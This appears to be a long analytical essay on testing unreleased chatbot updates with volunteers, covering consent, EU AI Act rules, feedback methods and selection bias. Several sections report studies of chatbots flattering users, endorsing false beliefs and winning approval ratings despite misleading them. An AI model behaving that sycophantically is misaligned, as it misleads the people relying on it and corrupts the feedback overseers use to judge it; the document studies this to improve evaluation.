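Public comparison sites already run blinded tests of unreleased models. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models that the site chooses partly at random, votes for one and then sees their names. In spring 2024, visitors came across models that no company had announced, with names such as "gpt2-chatbot". When OpenAI launched GPT-4o that May, one of its researchers confirmed that the model had been on the site as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot".

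These tests tend to involve short exchanges with an unfamiliar model that has no memory of the visitor. They also measure which answer people prefer, and HH did well on that. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tried 27 private variants on the site before it launched Llama 4. Meta then advertised the score of a variant tuned for conversation but released a different one. A company that runs an alpha phase could also end up releasing a model that its volunteers never tested, if it adjusts the candidate after they have finished.

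### Consent

Silent assignment works because users don't know about it, which is also why people object to it. The best-known dispute is over a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users that ran for a week in January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results. Facebook showed some users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words, then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. Users who saw fewer positive posts became more negative, but the effects were tiny. The share of positive words in their posts fell by about a tenth of a percentage point.

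The experiment drew a large reaction. Users had not known about it and could not refuse. The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. The journal that published the paper later issued a statement of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. It acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules for research on human subjects.

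Some of the anger may have been about experimentation itself. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions and can print them on the doctors' badges or hang them on posters. Participants generally accepted either plan if he imposed it on everyone. They were more likely to object if he randomly assigned patients to the two plans to learn which saved more lives. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn questioned how general this was in *Critical Condition* (2020). In their studies of corporate experiments, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. If that is right, people would object to a test of a flattering chatbot mainly because of the flattery.

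Defenders of silent tests reasonably reply that a launch without a test also exposes users without asking them. A trial of HH on one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have exposed 500,000 people, but a launch without a trial exposes all 500 million to the same fault. The company also learns less from such a launch because it has no comparison group.

This argument strongly supports testing, but it is weaker support for testing in secret, because the company could ask people before a trial and before a launch. It also depends on the company acting on what it learns. OpenAI tested HH on a small number of users and then released it to everyone else.

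A company has the strongest reason to ask users before assigning them a model when it already suspects a fault. In an ordinary A/B test, engineers think both versions are fit to release and want to know which is better. After the vibe check on HH, some staff had a specific reason to think that one version was worse for users. Assigning people to that version without telling them, to measure the damage, would be closer to what Facebook did. A company with such a suspicion should use volunteers or fix the model first.

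A candidate model can still harm testers who have consented to use it. The right to withdraw protects testers who notice that something is wrong, but someone whom the model has convinced that he is a genius may see no reason to leave. The company should therefore monitor testers for signs of harm and not rely on them to withdraw. Testers also share information about people who haven't agreed to take part, such as a husband whose wife asks the model about his drinking.

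### What EU law requires

Article 61 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*, requires a company testing an AI system on people in real-world conditions to obtain their freely given consent beforehand. The company must explain the nature and aims of the test, possible inconvenience, how long participation will last, the right to refuse or leave without giving a reason, and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. It must also give participants contact details, the test's identification number and a dated copy of their consent. These requirements don't obviously forbid blinding, since a company can explain the aims of a test without revealing who has which version.

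Article 60, as set out in RGPD's *Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*, also requires the company to submit a plan to the national authority and get approval, which it can generally assume after 30 days without an answer. The test may last six months, and the company can extend it by six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. The company must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability, report serious incidents, and delete the personal data of participants who leave and ask for deletion. It is also liable for damage under ordinary liability laws.

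These two articles cover only high-risk systems, and a general chatbot probably isn't one. Classification depends on intended use, and Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) lists employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as high-risk examples. Lawyers disagree about how this applies to general-purpose tools. DLA Piper (2026) writes that the user, not the provider, defines the intended purpose of multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* takes a stricter view, interpreting the European Commission's draft guidelines to mean that a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if the provider's instructions, technical documents and marketing do not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

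A voice feature might be more likely than a text chatbot to count as high-risk under the Act. The Act lists emotion recognition systems among its high-risk uses, and OpenAI advertised Advanced Voice Mode as a feature that "senses and responds to your emotions". It is unclear whether that slogan describes emotion recognition in the legal sense.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the high-risk requirements for the listed uses apply only from 2 December 2027. The amendment also extended Article 60 to more kinds of high-risk product, such as toys and lifts, but not to systems outside the high-risk category. An alpha test of a chatbot's manner in October 2026 would therefore almost certainly need no approval under Article 60, although European data protection law would still apply to the testers' conversations.

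A company could voluntarily adopt most of Article 61, which amounts to giving testers a page of clear information and a way to withdraw. Waiting up to 30 days for approval would be a greater burden. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, so waiting a month before each would have taken five months in total.

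## What testers' feedback reveals and what it misses

People often like the behaviour that an alpha phase is supposed to catch. Testers will complain if an update makes a chatbot worse at arithmetic, but some will rate it higher if it becomes too agreeable. Collecting more feedback of the same kind does not correct this bias, so the company needs to know which kinds of feedback share it and which can expose it.

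### People's preference for agreement

Before the GPT-4o update, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had found that answers often got higher ratings when they matched the user's stated view, and that optimising for those ratings could make answers less truthful. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both findings.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested what happens when the agreement concerns people's own lives. In their live experiment, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Each participant got one of two versions at random. An earlier paper, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, gives the instructions. One version had to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable,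 justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales:

| Rating | Approving version compared with disapproving version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
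| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged the person posting to be in the wrong. The results showed the same pattern. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

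The preference is real but far from universal. If ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the confidence interval for quality implies that a random person from the approving group would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. That would look like a clear win in an A/B test with thousands of users.

An ordinary update would probably produce a smaller preference. The two versions were opposites, whereas a real candidate model might only praise people's plans a little more often than its predecessor. Some participants may also have marked the second version down for condemning them. The researchers had no neutral version, and they found that people often read neutral replies as approval anyway.

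Testers can also miss excessive agreeableness in a model without particularly enjoying it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 beginner students to fix two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students were likely to have wrong ideas about the cause. They used a chatbot that endorsed those ideas for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other. Students relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the other, and did significantly worse at the task. But they rated both chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference in ratings, and 71% said they had noticed no difference between the two.

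People who read someone else's conversation with a flattering chatbot seem to react differently from the person being flattered. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read other people's conversations with chatbots and rate the chatbots' behaviour. In two of the three studies, the researchers had instructed some chatbots to flatter the user and others to challenge the user. Readers could easily tell them apart, but how sycophantic they found a chatbot had almost no relation to whether they wanted to use it (a correlation of −0.01 in both studies). These results appear to contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, most likely because Cheng's participants received the approval themselves, or at least imagined receiving it, and being flattered may be much more attractive than watching somebody else be flattered. No experiment has yet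 tested this explanation by giving the same conversations to both groups.

Warning testers about flattery would help some of them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites several studies in which some people who detected sycophancy became sceptical and others accepted it, including one who thought the chatbot was manipulating people "just not in a bad way". In the paper's mathematical model, a sycophantic chatbot can make a user more likely to spiral into a false belief even if the user knows its strategy. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its approval influenced them just as much. A tester who gives a low rating may therefore still have been influenced by the advice.

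### Thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices

A thumbs-up records that somebody approved of a reply or, in some systems, a whole conversation. It is quick to give and useful for faults that people recognise at once, such as a garbled table or a refusal to answer a harmless question, but much less useful for those they recognise later or never.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated. They used an automated classifier to look for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had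 acted on Claude's decisions or moral judgements in ways that went against their own values, and users often expressed regret in these conversations.

Testers can use a thumbs-down to report bad advice after it has gone wrong. For example, a tester who regrets sending his girlfriend a message that Claude wrote may come back and mark the conversation down. But testers have no reason to mark down a conversation in which Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory they still believe.

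These data don't prove that users preferred the risky replies, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The people who leave ratings may also change over time. The share of risky conversations rose during 2025, and the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users, or the mix of users who gave ratings had changed. A company that compares thumbs ratings before and after an update has the same problem, which is another reason to keep some volunteers on the old version.

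Asking testers to choose between two answers to the same prompt removes differences in topic and mood, so relatively few testers are needed to detect small changes in style. Flattery is also easier to notice beside a plainer answer. But testers are usually asked which answer is better, and they may notice the flattery and still choose it. Each comparison also covers only one reply, so an assistant that calls every idea brilliant may win every time, even though its praise becomes worthless with repetition.

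Companies often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will choose, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested whether such a model would correct the bias in users' clicks. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answer the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of them. If the model had scored answers that took over lower than the rest, their share of the selected answers should have fallen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, seemed less biased than users' clicks but did not correct the bias.

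### Return rates and session length

Return rates measure how many users come back within a day or a week, and session length measures how long they stay or how many messages they send. These engagement measures include people who never click or comment, and they can reveal serious faults. If a third of testers abandon the candidate after two days, something is probably wrong with it.

People who defend these measures argue that users eventually stop consulting an assistant that gives them bad advice, so the decision to return is more considered than a click. There is some evidence that people tire of the crudest flattery. Readers in the studies by Rehani and colleagues were less willing to use a chatbot if they found it eager to please and full of praise (correlations of −0.18 and −0.23), and more willing if it seemed enthusiastic (0.29 and 0.32). Uncritical agreement made practically no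 difference (0.01 and 0.07). If real users behave like these readers, developers could use a falling return rate to detect a chatbot that flatters crudely, but not one that calmly agrees with a bad decision. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people discussing their own conflicts were more willing to return to the approving version.

Session length is harder to interpret, because good and bad answers can both increase it. A student may stay for an hour because the chatbot is teaching her statistics or because it keeps misleading her. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, users of the agreeable chatbot spent more time relying on unhelpful answers. Some of the heaviest users of Claude consulted it compulsively over 40 to 300 or more exchanges, with questions such as whether to shower or eat first, and engagement data would make them look very satisfied.

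Choosing between candidates by how often users return has the same weakness as the A/B test that HH won. A single choice among eight candidates supplies three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), far less than training does. But repeated over many updates, such choices could gradually favour superficial tricks, such as ending every reply with an offer to do more. This is an argument about incentives, and nobody outside the companies can measure how large the effect has been.

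Measures of use are even weaker evidence in an alpha phase, because volunteers have agreed to use the candidate and may return out of duty or curiosity. A fall in use should prompt an investigation, but a rise is poor evidence for release, as HH's success in its A/B test showed.

### Written reports

A written report contains the tester's complaint and, if the form is well designed, the conversation that prompted it. From such a report, engineers can learn that the model now praises each paragraph of a cover letter before correcting it, whereas an A/B test might show only a two-point drop in satisfaction.

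Reports can also reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, covering July to December 2025. One user with health anxiety described asking ChatGPT for figures about illnesses. It supplied them without question and then offered more, which fed the anxiety. Each answer may have been accurate, polite and harmless for most people, and a test that checked the figures would have missed the problem.

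Some users on the forum had devised their own tests, such as proposing deliberately weak business ideas, asking the same question with the opposite slant, or pretending to be somebody else. They also compared ChatGPT with rival chatbots and with its earlier versions. Alpha testers could do the same, and they have the advantage of months of ordinary use. A teacher who has asked the old version to criticise her lesson plans every Sunday may quickly notice if the new version stops criticising them.

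Testers can misremember the old version, however. One Reddit user recalled the "April release" of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as too agreeable. The user may have meant the April 2025 update, which was notorious for flattering users. The report form could let testers run the same prompt on both versions instead of relying on memory. It should also record the exact version automatically, since the model's name may not identify it.

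The number of reports is an unreliable measure of how common a fault is. Wu and colleagues point out that users' posts can provide examples and possible faults but not rates, because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and said nothing. In an alpha phase, the number of testers is known, but testers differ in how readily they report problems. Twenty reports from 1,000 testers could mean that 2% encountered the fault, or that half did and few cared enough to report it.

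Some testers will complain about a change only because it is unfamiliar. A tester who is used to long answers may dislike short ones for a week and then prefer them. The company could ask again after two weeks, but testers may also stop complaining because they have adapted to a real fault. One Reddit user had learned to skip ChatGPT's compliments and look straight for the content, and would probably have stopped reporting the compliments even though the model still produced them. The company can also usefully compare testers' reports with those from volunteers who unknowingly remain on the old version, since some of those volunteers will complain about changes that never happened.

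Vocal users can organise a campaign, and the number of complaints is then weak evidence of how common a fault is. Suppose that 60 testers report that the candidate is "cold", and 45 of those reports arrive within three hours of a post on a testers' forum. The company has much less evidence than 60 independent observations would provide, because the later testers knew what to look for and perhaps what to write. It could collect private reports before opening a forum, then check whether the complaint appears in them. The campaign may still be right, and its examples deserve the same examination as anybody else's.

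Testers will also ask for opposite things. Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.46% of the discussions they collected expressed negative feelings about sycophantic behaviour and 9.96% expressed positive ones. These figures are rough because they come from counting emotional words, but the posts clearly show the disagreement. Some people blamed ChatGPT's validation for isolating users from their friends, while others said it had supported them through trauma or loneliness.

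Making a model warmer to satisfy some testers can make it less honest, which other testers complain about. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks and agreed more often with false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. A company that receives 50 requests for more warmth and 50 for more honesty therefore shouldn't average them. It can try to suit people's taste in tone, but it shouldn't decide by majority vote whether the model corrects mistakes.

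Testers' own settings can also affect their feedback. About 8% of the Reddit discussions concerned custom instructions for reducing flattery. A tester who has told ChatGPT to be blunt may find nothing wrong with a candidate that flatters other users. The form should record whether such instructions were active.

### Surveys and interviews

In a survey, every tester answers the same questions, including those who would never write a report, so the results can be used to estimate how many people noticed something. The answers depend heavily on the wording. For example, asking whether the assistant was objective would probably reveal little, because Cheng and colleagues reported in the 2025 version of their paper that participants mentioned objectivity about equally often after talking to approving and disapproving versions of an assistant.

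A worked example with invented numbers shows how much the question matters. Suppose that 100 testers have business plans as weak as the bakery plan described earlier and ask whether to resign from their jobs. The candidate gives all of them the flattering reply ("if your heart is in it, go for it"). Another 100 testers with similar plans get the frank reply from the old version, which advises them to wait. Everyone then fills in the same form:

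| Question and answer | Flattering reply | Frank reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you like this answer?" Yes | 76 | 61 |
| "Did it disagree when you were wrong?" Yes | 4 | 62 |
| "Did it disagree when you were wrong?" No | 31 | 3 |
| "Did it disagree when you were wrong?" I wasn't wrong | 65 | 35 |

The candidate is 15 points ahead on the first question. Answers to the second reveal a serious problem: 31 testers reported that the candidate failed to disagree, compared with 3 for the old version. In fact, the candidate did not disagree with any of the 100 testers, but the other 69 did not report it, mostly because they still thought their plan was good.

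The flattery itself makes that group larger, since approval makes people surer that they are right. Answers to the second question will therefore understate the fault most when the model has been most persuasive. The company would make this worse if it discarded "I wasn't wrong" as irrelevant. The jump from 35 to 65 is itself a warning, because the two groups had equally weak plans.

A question about what happened may work better than either of these: "Did the assistant advise you to resign, advise you to wait, or leave the decision to you?" A tester can answer without admitting a mistake, and a reviewer can check the answer against the conversation. The company could also ask testers how confident they are in their plan before and after the conversation. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, approval changed participants' opinion of their own behaviour more than twice as much as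 it changed their rating of the answers. Greater confidence can be justified if the plan is good, so the comparison is most useful for plans that reviewers have independently judged to be weak.

When a tester describes a model as "off", as some of OpenAI's expert testers did before the GPT-4o launch, an interviewer can ask what she means and which sentence bothered her. But interviews are a poor way to find out whether people were misled. Bo and colleagues interviewed their participants right after the task, and most still had not noticed how differently the two chatbots behaved.

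### Automated classification of transcripts

A company can have another language model read the conversations and label each one, for example by whether the assistant challenged a false claim. The result doesn't depend on testers noticing a fault or reporting it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used this approach on 1.5 million Claude conversations, more than human reviewers could have read, with a tool designed to protect users' privacy.

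The classifier was supposed to find users who treated Claude as their master, but it also flagged users who demanded that Claude call *them* master. Its summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. It examined each conversation separately, so it usually could not tell whether a user followed the advice afterwards.

Rehani and colleagues tested automated raters on 838 conversations, using the same eight statements as their human readers. Three language models each separated the sycophantic chatbots from the challenging ones, with average scores 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations apart. The human readers' scores were 2.3 and 1.6 standard deviations apart in the two studies. The wider gaps may not mean that the models were better judges. People rated the sycophantic chatbots as only slightly more enthusiastic than the others (3.93 against 3.51 out of 5 in one study), while GPT-4 gave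 them 4.92 against 2.76. The automated raters may have scored every statement according to how sycophantic the chatbot seemed overall. They would then be good at detecting obvious sycophancy but less reliable at identifying exactly what had changed.

The test was also easy, because the researchers had told the chatbots to behave in opposite ways. A milder change, like GG, would be a harder test. Before relying on a classifier, the company should check it on pairs of slightly different replies that human reviewers have already labelled.

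### Whether the bias can be corrected

Better questions clearly help people assess conversations they only read. Rehani and colleagues used statements such as "Disagreed with A's points" and "Questioned A's assumptions", which describe what the chatbot did rather than whether the reader liked it. Readers answered very differently for the two kinds of chatbot, even though sycophancy had no overall relation to their willingness to use one. There is much less evidence that these questions work for people describing their own conversations. A tester who doesn't know that her assumption is false can't easily notice that the chatbot failed to question it.

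Planted errors avoid this difficulty because the company already knows the right answer. It could give testers a budget with a missing rent payment, tell them it balances, and ask them to prepare a loan application with the candidate's help. It would then count how many applications still contained the mistake. Bo and colleagues used this method and found a large difference that their participants' ratings did not show. Their study was small, and its chatbots had unusual help from a separate model, which had seen the solutions and identified each student's misconceptions for them. The method also covers only the mistakes somebody thought to plant, and people may care less about an invented budget than about their own. The company should tell testers at enrolment that some exercises contain deliberate errors, and tell them afterwards which ones did.

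Independent review of transcripts is the best-supported way to detect uncritical agreement in testers' real conversations. If a model praises a tester's plan to open a bakery, for example, the reviewer has no stake in the plan and isn't the one being praised. But the reviewer may not know everything the tester knows, such as that a relative has promised to cover any losses, and could mistake reasonable encouragement for flattery. Reviewers also need permission to read conversations that may be private, and the testers who refuse may be the ones discussing their marriages or health.

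None of these studies tried its method in a company's test of an unreleased update, so it is unknown how much of the bias would remain. Reviewers should probably focus on conversations that the tester liked but the classifier marked as uncritical, because the ratings alone would not reveal the faults in them. They should also read a random sample of the conversations that the classifier passed, since otherwise the company would not learn what the classifier had missed.

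## How far volunteers represent all users

Careful questions and transcript reviews can show a company what happened to its testers, but the company plans to release the update to everyone, so it also needs to know whether other users would react the same way. Selection bias is the error that arises when participants differ from the people the company wants to describe. An alpha phase is especially prone to it because testers choose to join.

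AI companies don't appear to have published comparisons of their alpha testers with their other users. The closest evidence comes from test programmes for ordinary software.

### Who joins test programmes

In 2010 Mozilla surveyed users of the Firefox 4 beta, an unfinished version of its browser. More than 30,000 replied, about 7% of the beta's users (*Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users?*, 2010). Of the respondents, 96% were male, over 75% were younger than 35, and 71% rated their technical skills as advanced. Mozilla called the group "far from representative" of Firefox users in general. It gave no matching figures for ordinary users, so the size of the difference is unclear. Men may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

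Microsoft runs a similar programme, Windows Insider, for people who want early versions of Windows. OnMSFT's *Watch Gabe Aul share juicy stats about the Windows 10 Insider program* reports Microsoft's own figures, in which 46% of members had a technology job, 20% were students, and 54% had joined because they "love Windows". This last group would be the biggest problem in a test of a chatbot's manner, because the equivalent volunteers would already love the chatbot.

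*A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues, 2018), the largest direct comparison, found mostly small differences between the two groups. It examined 77,028 devices with a beta version of ESET's security software and 499,142 with the standard version. The data included technical details and locations for nearly all the devices, and questionnaire answers from about 5% of the users.

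| Measure | Beta testers | Standard users |
|---|---|---|
| Located in the United States | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| Located in Iran | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| Average age | 33.0 | 35.7 |
| Men aged 31 to 40 with a college education | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| Self-rated computer skill (1 to 6) | 4.46 | 4.18 |
| Sensitivity about privacy (1 to 6) | 4.76 | 4.81 |
| Looked at the installation folder during setup | 2.6% | 1.1% |

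Compared with standard users, testers were slightly younger, more confident and more often IT technicians, but their hardware was similar. The largest difference by far was geographical. Stavova and colleagues concluded that the testers represented standard users reasonably well, and that ESET's policy of accepting everybody seemed sufficient.

That conclusion is fair for finding conflicts between a program and people's computers, since only 52 standard devices had hardware and software combinations missing from the beta group. It is less convincing for the people themselves. The questionnaire respondents included 109 college-educated women aged 71 to 80 among standard users and none among beta testers, where the same rate would have produced about 25. The study covered only English-language installations, so it can't show whether English speakers volunteer more often.

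Heavy users are probably over-represented among volunteers. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compares people who did and did not get a new release. Without random assignment, 69% of those who got it were highly engaged users, compared with 45% of those who did not. In a randomised experiment, the figures were 50% and 45%.

Some gaps between chatbot testers and other users follow from the entry rules. OpenAI offered its 2024 voice alpha only to paying subscribers, so people on the free plan could not take part. Other gaps are plausible guesses. People who use a chatbot all day have the most reason to care about an update, while those who open it twice a month or find its settings confusing would probably be scarce among testers. An invitation in English would put off many people who chat in Hindi or Portuguese. ESET's testers were almost exactly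 as sensitive about privacy as its other users, but people tell a chatbot far more than they tell a security program, so privacy concerns could keep more people out of a chatbot alpha.

### When the mix of testers matters

Testers who differ from typical users can still give accurate results. In 2011 Mozilla asked users of pre-release Firefox to share performance data, and fewer than 3% agreed. Mozilla could check for bias because nearly every copy of Firefox already reported its start-up time. *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (Mozilla, 2011) reports no significant difference in start-up times between those who had agreed and users in general. The estimated difference was about 2%, plus or minus roughly eight percentage points.

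*Towards Inclusive Software Engineering Through A/B Testing* (Niculescu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft experiment that compared two designs for the first screens people see on a new PC. About 150 paid participants tried each design, and overall the designs did equally well. But with the new design, women were 18% more likely to sign up for OneDrive, a file-storage service, while men were 21% less likely. These results were only borderline significant, so part of the gap may have been chance.

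Microsoft happened to recruit equal numbers of men and women, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. In a group that was 96% male, like Mozilla's survey respondents, the same effects would have produced a fall of about 19% (assuming both sexes had signed up equally often with the old design). Microsoft would then have concluded the new design was much worse.

The mix of testers distorts a result if people's reasons for joining are related to what the company is measuring. Willingness to share data had little to do with how fast Firefox started, but willingness to test a chatbot is probably more closely related to how people feel about its personality.

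### How a small correlation becomes a large error

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expressed this relationship as an exact formula:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

- *f* is the share of the population that takes part, so *f* = *n*/*N* for *n* participants in a population of *N* people.
- σ (sigma) is the outcome's standard deviation across the whole population, which measures how widely people's values spread around the average.
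- ρ (rho) is the correlation across the whole population between the outcome and taking part, with 1 for people who take part and 0 for everyone else. It is positive if people with higher values are more likely to take part.

For example, suppose that five of a chatbot's ten users are satisfied (scored as 1) and five are not (scored as 0). Only two users volunteer, both of them satisfied. The volunteers' average is 1 and the true average is 0.5, so the error is 0.5. Here *f* is 0.2, so the square root is 2. The standard deviation and the correlation are both 0.5. The formula also gives an error of 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

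Now suppose that a chatbot has 800 million users and 800,000 volunteer, so *f* = 0.001. Assume a correlation of only 0.005 between volunteering and satisfaction. The error is

0.005 × √(0.999/0.001) × σ = 0.005 × 31.6 × σ ≈ 0.16σ.

If the standard deviation (σ) is 20 points on a 100-point scale, the volunteers' average is about three points, or 0.16σ, too high. The 800,000 volunteers therefore estimate the average about as accurately as a random sample of 40 people, whose typical error is σ/√40, also about 0.16σ.

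The company might not notice the error, because if it treated the volunteers as a random sample, it would calculate a margin of error of about 0.04 points for an estimate that was three points wrong. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

The correlation of 0.005 is an assumption, and nobody has published a measurement of it for chatbot testers. Meng found one of about this size for Donald Trump's supporters in a large online survey before the 2016 US presidential election. They were slightly less likely than other voters to take part and report their choice, so the correlation was negative. People's reasons for answering a political survey may have little in common with their reasons for testing a chatbot, and the result is very sensitive to the number chosen:

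| Assumed correlation | Error, in standard deviations | Error if σ is 20 points | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.6 points | About 1,000 people |
| 0.005 | 0.16 | 3.2 points | About 40 people |
| 0.013 | 0.41 | 8.2 points | About 6 people |

The last row uses a gap measured in another setting. In the observational data in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, people who got the new release used their devices about 0.41 standard deviations more than others did. If chatbot volunteers differed from other users by that much, the correlation would be about 0.013. So 0.005 may be too low for outcomes closely tied to heavy use, though it could easily be too high for others.

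A correlation as small as 0.005 can correspond to an ordinary difference in willingness to volunteer. Suppose that half of all users dislike flattery, and that 116 in every 100,000 of them volunteer, compared with 84 in every 100,000 of the others. The correlation between disliking flattery and volunteering is then 0.005, and people who dislike flattery make up 58% of the volunteers instead of 50%.

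Inviting more volunteers would not necessarily help. If the company recruited eight million people and users who disliked flattery were still about 1.4 times as likely to join, those users would still make up 58% of the group. The correlation would rise to about 0.016, cancelling the benefit of the larger sample. A correlation of 0.005 is also impossible in a test with 1,000 people, because the maximum for a yes-or-no question that splits 800 million users evenly is about 0.001. How much more likely one group is to join than another is usually easier to think about than the correlation.

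The company cannot calculate the correlation from testers' answers alone, because everyone who answered took part. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) explains that it can be estimated from an outside benchmark. A chatbot company has some benchmarks, such as how often all users clicked "thumbs down" on the old version, but no such record of how many users are lonely. It could compare the volunteers' clicks from before the test with everyone else's.

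The formula also leaves out errors that don't come from who takes part. *Big data, big problems* (2021) makes this point in reply to researchers who had used the formula to criticise two large surveys of Covid vaccination. For example, if flattery persuades testers that a bad answer is good, their ratings will be misleading even if the testers are perfectly representative.

### Quotas, weights and invitations

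A company can set quotas, such as half the places for people on the free plan and a fixed share for each large country. This works for traits the company knows before the test begins. Niculescu and colleagues found such targeted sampling impractical at Microsoft, partly because traits are connected. For example, laptops are more common in the United States, so recruiting more laptop owners would also bring in more Americans. Microsoft also knew little about people who had just switched on a new PC. A chatbot company is in a better position because it usually has months of account history, though it may have only a rough idea of a user's age or job.

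Microsoft made the whole random sample large enough to include enough people from the smallest group of interest. If the company needs 1,000 women and only 4% of its sample are women, it needs a sample of 25,000 people. The larger sample gives a more precise result for the women who take part, but they may still differ from the women who don't.

Reweighting corrects the mix after the test by counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. Suppose 960 men give the candidate an average of 80 points and 40 women give it an average of 70. The plain average is 79.6. If half of all users are women, the company can count each sex as half the result, which gives 75. This result is less precise because each woman's answer now counts 24 times as much as a man's, making it about as noisy as an unweighted average from 154 people. Reweighting also can't correct for the absence of a group,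 such as older women, if none of its members took part.

The best evidence for this kind of adjustment comes from Windows. Li, Kivett and colleagues (2011), in *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software*, studied crashes and usage among millions of users. Of the 18 characteristics they examined, five mattered most for reliability, including the number of programs people ran and whether the manufacturer had installed Windows. All five differed between the beta and the final release. Adjusting for them made Microsoft's reliability predictions about 59% more accurate.

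That is a large improvement, though it doesn't mean the adjusted predictions were right. The improvement may also be harder to repeat with a chatbot. A crash depends largely on things a computer can record, while the effect of a flattering answer depends on what readers already believe and how much they want to hear it. Meng warns that weighting often reduces the error without removing it, because the weights depend on an incomplete understanding of why people took part.

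If the company invites users at random, it no longer hears only from people who read its blog or noticed a banner. But people who are invited can still refuse, and more than 97% of them will if acceptance is as low as it was for Mozilla's performance data. The company can send reminders or pay people for their time, then check whether late and reluctant testers give different answers from keen ones. A large difference would suggest that the people who never replied might differ from both groups.

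The company can also recruit from groups that rarely apply. In 2010, Mozilla planned to reach out to women, older people and less technical users. A chatbot company could work with libraries, adult education colleges or charities. Recruitment is the only remedy when a group has no volunteers at all, but the people recruited may not be typical of the group. A 75-year-old who agrees to test unreleased software at her library is probably more confident with computers than most people her age.

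All these methods rely on the assumption that testers of a given kind resemble other users of that kind. They fail when an unmeasured trait affects both who joins and how people respond. In an invented example, 20% of users are lonely. After three weeks with a very warm candidate, 30% of lonely users and 2% of other users have started seeing less of their friends. Among all users, the rate is

0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 2% = 7.6%.

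Now suppose that lonely people are less likely to volunteer and make up only 5% of testers. The rate among testers is

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%.

The company notices that only a tenth of its testers are women and reweights the results so that women count for half. If loneliness is equally common among male and female testers, both groups have a rate of 3.4%, so reweighting leaves the result at 3.4% and the company still misses more than half of the harm. Quotas for women would give the same result. Random invitations would help only if they changed how many lonely people accepted. Recruiting through a charity for isolated people might bring in some lonely people, but the company would not know how much weight to give them.

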